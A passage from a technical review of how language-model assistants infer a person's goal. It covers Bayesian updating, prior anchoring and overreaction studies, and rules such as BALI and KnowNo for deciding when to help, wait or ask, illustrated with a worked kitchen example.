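To separate anchoring from poor tracking, researchers could change which goal is plausible while keeping the actions the same. Suppose the kitchen has two spots, A and B, equally far from the person. In one version the plants are at A and the stove is at B, and in the other they trade places. The person takes the same two steps toward A in both. With prior odds of 14 to 1 for pasta over plants and a likelihood ratio of 64 for the two steps, the possible answers are:

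| | Plants at A | Stove at A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Plants, 4.6 to 1 | Pasta, 896 to 1 |
| Model anchored on the prior | Pasta, 14 to 1 | Pasta, 14 to 1 |
| Model that ignores the prior | Plants, 64 to 1 | Pasta, 64 to 1 |

The swap is not quite enough, because a model that has lost track of where the person is can't use the steps. It may then sensibly fall back on pasta, and its answers would look anchored. The researchers should therefore run both versions again with a record, written by a program, of the person's position and the distance to each spot. If the model then follows Bayes' rule, the problem was keeping track of the position. If it still names pasta in both versions, it is giving the behaviour too little weight. Changing the order of the goals between runs would expose any preference for the first one listed.

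The Blocks World problems could test this if only the letters on the blocks were changed. The true tower would spell a word in one version and a wrong candidate would spell one in the other, with the same moves in both. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* proposes replacing familiar names with meaningless ones. That would show whether a model depends on familiar names, but it would leave no plausible goal for the moves to contradict.

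### Calculating the posterior outside the model

Gelpí and colleagues compared GPT-4o's direct judgements with those of LAIP, their system that takes likelihoods from the same model and applies Bayes' rule in a separate program. In their first experiment, a person starts in a room from which only a Chinese restaurant is visible. The person walks past that restaurant until a Japanese one comes into view, finds the Japanese one closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one. A Mexican restaurant is open throughout. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

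GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, and every method used them. For each hypothesis, LAIP used GPT-4o to estimate the probability of each possible move, given what the person could see at the time. With a uniform prior, the probability of the correct hypothesis rose from 5 percent to 48.4 percent. When GPT-4o judged the probabilities directly, it gave that hypothesis 1.2 percent, and prompting it to reason step by step raised this only to 11.9 percent.

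Because the prior was uniform, LAIP's advantage isn't evidence for or against the value of a language prior. The direct judge's mistake doesn't look like anchoring either, because 1.2 percent is less than an even split over the hypotheses would give. Two more elaborate prompting methods assigned increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, the meal the person ended up eating. They relied on the last action and neglected the walk before it.

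A second scenario produced the same kind of error. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes she eats something else because she is ill or has little choice. LAIP gave her true preferences a combined probability of 0.37. The direct judge gave them 0.05 and gave 0.62 to a taste for plain or comfort food. It put too much weight on what she ate because it did not account for her illness and limited choice.

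In another version, Gelpí and colleagues gave the language model the prior and a table of likelihoods and asked it to work out the posterior. GPT-4o did this as well as the formula, while two of the smaller models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly worse. GPT-4o could therefore give way to contrary evidence when it had the evidence as numbers. It struggled instead to judge how probable the actions were under each hypothesis, and considering one hypothesis at a time seems to have helped.

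The gain was largest on MMToM-QA questions where a person looks into a container and leaves the contents behind. GPT-4 answered 2.7 percent of these correctly by itself and 80.4 percent with LAIP. LAIP raised accuracy much less on questions where the person has a false belief, from 42.7 to 46.6 percent.

### Beliefs that move too far

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule can't predict the direction of their next change of mind. Someone who expected tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate should already have raised it today. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test by fitting a line to many changes of belief:

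change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

M should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is entrenchment. If it is negative, high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which suggests overreaction to new information.

When models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, meaning that the models became more convinced of their first impression as they wrote. This is a reason not to let a model deliberate at length over a prior. But He and colleagues examined how beliefs change during a model's own reasoning and left its response to new outside evidence for later work, so their result doesn't show what happens when a person acts against the prior.

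Akke, Yang and colleagues did supply outside evidence in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), and found the opposite. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments and saw the results before choosing more. In one task, each model had ten rounds of five experiments to find the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the first one believed in each ingredient. These estimates agreed fairly well with the experiments the models chose (correlation 0.76).

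M was negative at every step, which is evidence of overreaction because it means that the direction of the changes in belief was predictable. A second measure also indicated overreaction. Beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones, and the researchers infer that the first results overwrote most of the prior belief. A large first move is not an error by itself, since early data are often the most informative.

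Akke and colleagues also varied how much prior knowledge the models could use. One prompt gave the real chemical names, another replaced most of them with labels such as "ligand_1", and a third disguised the task entirely by using options such as car brands and trees. The models overreacted to a similar degree in all three. Chemical knowledge improved performance by roughly one round of experiments, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 rounds.

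Noisy measurement can look like overreaction. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.5 but the readings vary between 0.4 and 0.6. A lower reading will usually follow a high one, so M is negative even though the belief hasn't changed. The researchers corrected for this and still found overreaction. The same noise would usually lower M in the earlier study too, so the entrenchment there may be slightly stronger than it appears.

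The chemistry results are the best evidence against language models in general keeping their priors despite contrary evidence, because the models were fairly recent and had real prior knowledge of the subject. However, the models were updating beliefs about the best ligand from chemistry results, rather than beliefs about a goal from human actions. Simpler tests also suggest that models don't generally resist evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips, and that most of their errors come from a poor prior. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that larger ones identified types of user more accurately, but could adjust their estimates too much after coin flips.

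The strength of the evidence may matter more than the strength of the prior. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and others in which language models also overreacted to weak signals. In the kitchen example, a model with both tendencies would infer too much from one step toward the balcony and too little from the person filling the watering can.

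In the chemistry study, the models kept proposing experiments close to those in their prompt, even when their reasoning said they intended to explore. They explored more widely when the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and let the models use them only through a statistical program. The researchers recommend keeping prior knowledge separate from the data, which is the arrangement when a language model supplies the prior and a separate program weighs the actions.

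### Training models to update

The simplest way to update a language model's beliefs is to add each new observation to its prompt. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that the resulting beliefs often contradict earlier observations. Training can work better than prompting alone, at least in small models.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The 624 simulated travellers differed in their preferences for departure time, flight length, number of stops and price. The researchers compared the models with a Bayesian program that started from a uniform prior. They then trained copies of three small models on either the correct answers or the Bayesian program's recommendations,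 including its wrong guesses.

The table shows the percentage of new choices predicted correctly, where chance is 33%. The trained models are versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2, untrained | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
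| Gemma 2, trained on the program's guesses | 57 | 76 |

Training on the guesses probably worked better because they show what to recommend while the traveller's preferences are still uncertain. A correct answer in the first round depends on knowledge that nobody watching the traveller could have. The training also raised Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37 to 66 percent on hotel recommendations and from 54 to 73 percent on real products in an online shop.

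Besides failing to update its beliefs, untrained Gemma could not turn known preferences into a choice of flight. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian program's estimate of the traveller's preferences, its accuracy rose only from 37 to 38 percent, so better beliefs alone would not have helped much.

With 500 real people as travellers, untrained models instead did well from the first round but did not improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to prior expectations, since most people want cheap flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option as a common default in untrained models. This is the closest match to a language prior that persists despite contrary behaviour. The assumption suits most travellers, but the models adapt little to someone who repeatedly picks expensive direct flights.

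With these real travellers, the trained models improved over the rounds and did better than the Bayesian program. The program gives zero probability to any preference that doesn't predict the traveller's choice, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the true preference. A Boltzmann likelihood would have avoided that.

In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the same trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version of Gemma trained on the program's guesses matched the program's recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on correct answers. Making one of the traveller's choices random had no significant effect on either figure, but making three random lowered both.

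The researchers also decoded each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity and calculated which flight those beliefs favoured. The model trained on guesses recommended flights about as well as its beliefs allowed. The model trained on correct answers did not use all the information it had about the traveller when recommending flights. Copying the first model's beliefs into the second closed only part of the gap between the two.

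A trained model can also output its beliefs explicitly. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) trains a model to write its next message together with a probability for each of six possible orderings of the opponent's priorities. A designer can check how each message from the opponent changed the posterior, although the prior and likelihood are no longer separate.

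*BASIL* (2025) trains a model without an outside teacher. It prompts the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then trains it to prefer posteriors that fit the prior and likelihoods. This can teach the model to update consistently, but it doesn't correct the prior.

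## Helping, waiting or asking under an uncertain goal

An assistant needs more than a posterior over goals to decide what to do. Suppose the person in the kitchen has fetched water, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.70 to making pasta, 0.25 to making tea and 0.05 to watering the plants. The assistant could start the pasta, boil the kettle (which helps with both pasta and tea), wait to see more, or ask. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, how much an interruption would bother the person, and how soon the person's own actions will reveal the goal.

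### What each choice costs

The table uses invented figures for the minutes a person loses compared with perfect help. If the assistant never helps, the person loses 3 minutes. If it starts the pasta for someone who wants something else, the person loses those 3 minutes and 3 more for putting everything away. If it asks a question, the person loses 1 minute, and the assistant then helps with the right goal. The sharpened prior is an overconfident version of the language prior, made by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which gives 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005.

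| | If pasta | If tea | If plants | Expected cost, language prior | Expected cost, sharpened prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the pasta | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Boil the kettle | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Like CLIPS, the assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost. It asks when it uses the language prior, but with the sharpened prior it starts the pasta and expects to lose 0.70 minutes. If the language prior matches the true frequencies, starting the pasta loses 1.80 minutes on average and is the wrong choice on 30 evenings in 100.

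Starting the pasta beats asking only if the probability of pasta is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A prior of 0.80 would also be overconfident but harmless here, because the assistant would still ask.

Even with the same posterior, the best choice changes with the time lost to a question or a wrong start. If the person is on the phone and a question would take 2 minutes, the assistant should boil the kettle. If a wrong start would waste only 3 minutes because there is nothing to put away, it should start the pasta. Waiting is best when the person's next action is about to reveal the goal, since the person then loses only the time spent waiting. Questions are most useful when the person's actions don't distinguish between goals, such as pasta and tea.

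Software designers have long weighed whether a program should act, ask the user or do nothing. Horvitz did so in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a system that schedules meetings.

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a household assistant that looks for steps useful under several goals. It samples possible goals, predicts how the person would pursue each one, and scores every intermediate step:

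value = a × P(step is needed) × time saved − b × robot's effort − c × disturbance

The probability is the share of sampled goals that involve the step, the disturbance is how far the step would change the home from its original state, and a, b and c are fixed weights. In one example, a person picks up two forks. The assistant infers that they are setting two places but can't tell at which table, so it hands them two plates instead of guessing. Similarly, in the kitchen, boiling the kettle has a 0.95 chance of being useful, compared with 0.70 for getting out a saucepan.

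### BALI: a rule for when to ask

BALI, the cooking assistant by Ghose and colleagues, can ask as well as help. The person and the robot take turns, and the person starts with an action and a loose preference such as "I want something sweet and healthy". On each turn, BALI goes through four steps:

1. A language model condenses the person's preferences and actions into one sentence.
2. It proposes dishes and scores how well each one fits the preferences and actions.
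3. If the goal is uncertain enough, the robot asks a question.
4. The robot looks a few turns ahead and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total score.

The action scores come from another language model, which rates how relevant each action is to each plausible dish and preference. Cutting fruit is highly relevant to a fruit parfait, for instance, and frying bacon is not. With F for these ratings and w for adjustable weights, the score is:

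score(action) = Σ w × F(goal, action) + Σ w × F(preference, action)

An action that suits several dishes can score well even if no single dish is probable. In BALI, the model is given the person's actions before it scores the dishes, so its probabilities are direct estimates based on those actions, not a language prior.

BALI asks a question when the entropy H of those probabilities exceeds a scaled interruption cost:

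H > C(t) × log n

Here n is the number of plausible goals. The cost C(t) is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking repeatedly. Since log n is the maximum entropy for n goals, C(t) sets the fraction of maximum uncertainty that justifies a question.

To choose a question, BALI considers the possible answers to each candidate and estimates how much the entropy would fall:

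expected reduction = H − Σ P(answer) × H(goals given that answer)

The question "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" scores well if the main candidates are oatmeal and a parfait. For simplicity, BALI treats all answers as equally likely, which overrates questions about improbable goals. In the kitchen example, "Are you making food?" should reduce entropy by 0.88 bits, while "Are you watering the plants?" should reduce it by only 0.29 bits because the answer will nearly always be no. If both answers are treated as equally likely, the estimates become 0.75 and 0.66 bits.

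The robot in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) minimises the expected total effort of travelling and asking. When a fire and a net could both block its way, it asks about the fire first, because the fire is probably an obstacle and the answer will probably make a question about the net unnecessary. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) considers how easily a person can answer a question as well as its information gain, since a hard question may get a wrong or uncertain answer and lead to more questions.

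### What the cooking experiments found

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated interactions with 30 recipes, which took 22.7 steps on average. The table covers the harder version, in which the robot had no list of recipes. Extra steps are steps beyond the number the recipe needed.

| Method | Extra steps | Top guess correct (% of turns) | True goal in top three (% of turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4 | 87.3 |
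| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4 | 74.9 |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8 | 87.3 |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7 | 89.8 |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2 | 98.8 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9 | 98.9 |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was right about as often as GOOD's, but BALI caused roughly a third as many extra steps, so most of that improvement must come from how BALI chooses its actions. GOOD acted on its single most probable goal and ignored what the person did, while BALI looked ahead and favoured actions that suited several goals. Adding questions made the top guess much more accurate but saved fewer steps than the change in how actions were chosen. The robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per interaction.

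When BALI could ask questions, its last wrong guess reportedly came 6 to 7 percent of the way through the interaction. This is hard to reconcile with its top guess being wrong on more than a fifth of turns.

When the robot knew the 30 recipes, questions raised the accuracy of its top guess only from 62.5 to 64.0 percent. Another version replaced the language model's goal and relevance scores with scores learned from sample action sequences, including 300,000 for goal prediction. Questions raised that version's accuracy from 68.4 to 95.0 percent, and the extra steps disappeared. Good probabilities seem to make questions much more useful, but nobody has that many recordings of people cooking in one home.

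The simulated people never made mistakes. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot and members of their research group. Each turn took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. In one trial, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, learned it was the bowl, and helped make a salad.

### How overconfidence silences questions

A prior that is too sharp lowers entropy, so an assistant using a rule like BALI's asks fewer questions when it is overconfident. The kitchen's language prior has 68 percent of the maximum entropy for three goals, and the sharpened prior has 35 percent. With C(t) at 0.5, the assistant would ask with the language prior but not with the sharpened one. Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes, because it is the same whether a mistake would waste ten seconds or ruin dinner.

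Other rules have the same weakness. *MIGU* (2026) first narrows the possible interpretations of an instruction to the most probable ones that together reach 90 percent. It then compares the value of acting on the most likely one with the value of asking one question. In the kitchen, this would discard the plants, and if the prior gave pasta 0.90, only pasta would remain and there would be nothing to ask about. *PACT* (2026), which limits how many questions a robot can ask each day, includes a prompt that tells a language model to ask when its predictions about the person conflict or don't point to a reliable intention. If the predictions agree on the wrong goal, the robot won't ask.

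Conformal prediction, described earlier as a way to turn a prior into a list of goals, can restore the missing questions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". KnowNo then takes the probability the model gives to each option's letter and keeps every option above a threshold. If more than one remains, the robot asks for help.

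The threshold is set using about 400 situations in which the researchers know the right answer, so it reflects how accurate the model's confidence has been. Suppose the kitchen assistant uses the sharpened prior every evening and aims for 90 percent coverage. The true goal is tea on about 25 percent of the labelled evenings, but the prior gives tea a probability of only 0.11. The threshold has to fall to 0.11 to reach the coverage target, so both pasta and tea stay on the list and the assistant asks.

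A real robot in an office kitchen received requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 67 percent of trials and completed roughly three-quarters of the tasks. A rule that treated the model's probabilities as accurate needed help in 81 percent of trials to complete about as many. A robot that never asked completed 51 percent. In a separate test of planning alone, GPT-3.5 was biased toward the last options on the list, but KnowNo still met its target of 85 percent correct plans by asking more often.

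KnowNo guarantees a chosen success rate if people answer accurately and the robot can carry out its plans. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this guarantee, as usual with conformal prediction, holds only on average over situations like the labelled ones used for calibration.

Later work aims to reduce the number of questions or make them more appropriate. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to leave fewer options on the list, so the robot asks for help less often. *Introspective Planning* gives the model examples of reasoning about uncertainty, so that its uncertainty better matches how ambiguous the task is. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Its robot asks what the person meant if several actions remain, and asks for a demonstration if only "none of the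 above" remains. It did 30 percent better in ambiguous situations than earlier methods that relied on an uncalibrated model.

### Whether language models ask, and whether answers help

If the designer lets a language model decide whether to help, wait or ask, it may never ask. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) gave four open-weight models planning problems in which a person had told a robot only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan that the person expected the robot to follow, which contained clues to the missing goals. None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about how the models usually behave, because the prompts told them to name all the goals and mark their final answer, so asking a question would have broken the instructions.

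The researchers then told three of the models to write questions. A DeepSeek model that knew the goals answered them, and the researchers asked the three models for the goals again. With one pair of prompts, Gemma named exactly the right goals in 42 percent of block-stacking problems, up from 13 percent. But Qwen did so in only 37 percent of problems about planetary rovers, down from 52 percent. Across all five domains, 36 percent of Qwen's answers included goals that the person didn't have, up from 11 percent.

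Some of the answers contained false statements, while others listed the goals, which left the models little to infer. All the models were fairly small, so stronger ones may ask better questions and use the answers better.

The times in the table are calculated as if an answer always leads to the right help. If more than 1 in 40 answers led the assistant to the wrong goal, and each mistake wasted 6 minutes, boiling the kettle would be better than asking.

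### Help that confirms a wrong guess

When an assistant starts helping with the wrong goal, the person may go along with it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes this happening in the research that led to Microsoft's Office Assistant in the 1990s. Experts watched the screens of people using Excel, guessed what they were trying to do, and typed advice. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. Even when it was wrong, they often took it seriously and tried the features it described. The experts took this as confirmation of their guesses and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and wrote advice that began "if you are trying to do x".

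The same thing could happen in the kitchen. Suppose the assistant puts a saucepan of water on the stove, and the person turns on the heat. Without the assistant's help, that action might have probability 0.8 for someone who wants pasta and 0.1 for someone who wants tea. But with the saucepan already there, perhaps half of the people who want tea would turn on the heat. The likelihood ratio in favour of pasta then falls from 8 to 1.6. An assistant that uses the old likelihoods raises the odds of pasta against tea from 2.8 to 22, when they should rise only to 4.5.

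This differs from the mistake that CLIPS avoids by treating the assistant's own actions as interventions. Turning on the heat is the person's action and does count as evidence, but the assistant has to calculate its likelihood given the help already provided:

P(person's action | goal, assistant's action)

*More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a likelihood of this kind. It assumes that people tend to accept a suggested action when they are unsure and follow their own judgement when they are confident.

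The person may also change their mind. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) models the probability that someone steering a robot will switch to the goal the robot's movements indicate. The robot infers both the person's goal and their willingness to switch. Its designers wanted it to guide people toward better goals, but an assistant with a bad prior could guide them toward worse ones.

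A change of mind also corrupts the data for checking the prior. Suppose that on half the evenings when people want tea, they give in and make pasta, and the assistant records pasta as their goal. If they originally wanted pasta on 140 of 200 evenings and tea on 50, the records would show 165 for pasta and 25 for tea, which would make the sharpened prior look nearly right. A designer can avoid this by confirming goals before the assistant starts to help.

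Another remedy is to show people what the robot has inferred. The robot arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) moves so that its inferred goal is obvious. If the most direct path could lead to either a tissue or a cup, the arm moves more clearly toward the one it has inferred the person wants. In experiments reported in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), every way of displaying the robot's inferred goal made that goal match the person's more often and change less often. The inference method was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people adjusted their steering. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) studies how such displays change people's actions, in order to improve the inference. For example, if people stop steering once they see that the robot has inferred their goal correctly, the absence of a correction is also evidence about their goal.

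### Actions that reveal the goal

A robot can also learn a person's goal by letting them make the choice that reveals it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (September 2026) presented a robot that steers a task toward critical decision points, where people with different goals would act differently. Suppose the ingredients on the counter could become either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients but puts nothing in the bowl or the pan, so the person has to choose between the two, which reveals the dish.

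To find these points, the method compares what people would do next under every pair of goals and adds up the differences. The planner looks four actions ahead and balances this total against how many recipes each action would suit. In simulations with 30 recipes, the robot and the person needed few extra steps:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
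| Choosing actions to gain the most information | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Helping with the likeliest goal (Bayesian Delegation) | 11.0 |

The robot that sought the most information often took unhelpful actions to get it, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. Choosing actions that suited many recipes was not enough by itself either, because a robot that considered only this kept avoiding the specific actions the dish required.

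The method used a uniform prior over a known list of recipes, so these results aren't evidence about language priors. Its measure of disagreement is still useful for them because, as defined, it doesn't weight the goals by their probability. An overconfident prior lowers entropy, but it wouldn't make a decision point look uninformative by this measure. In the kitchen, the assistant could boil the kettle and watch whether the person reaches for a saucepan or a mug.

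The simulated people followed the same kinds of action sequences used to train the goal predictor, which probably made their goals easier to recognise. The researchers tested a physical robot in two cooking case studies, with one of them as the cook. The new method took one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the other methods took between seven and ten.
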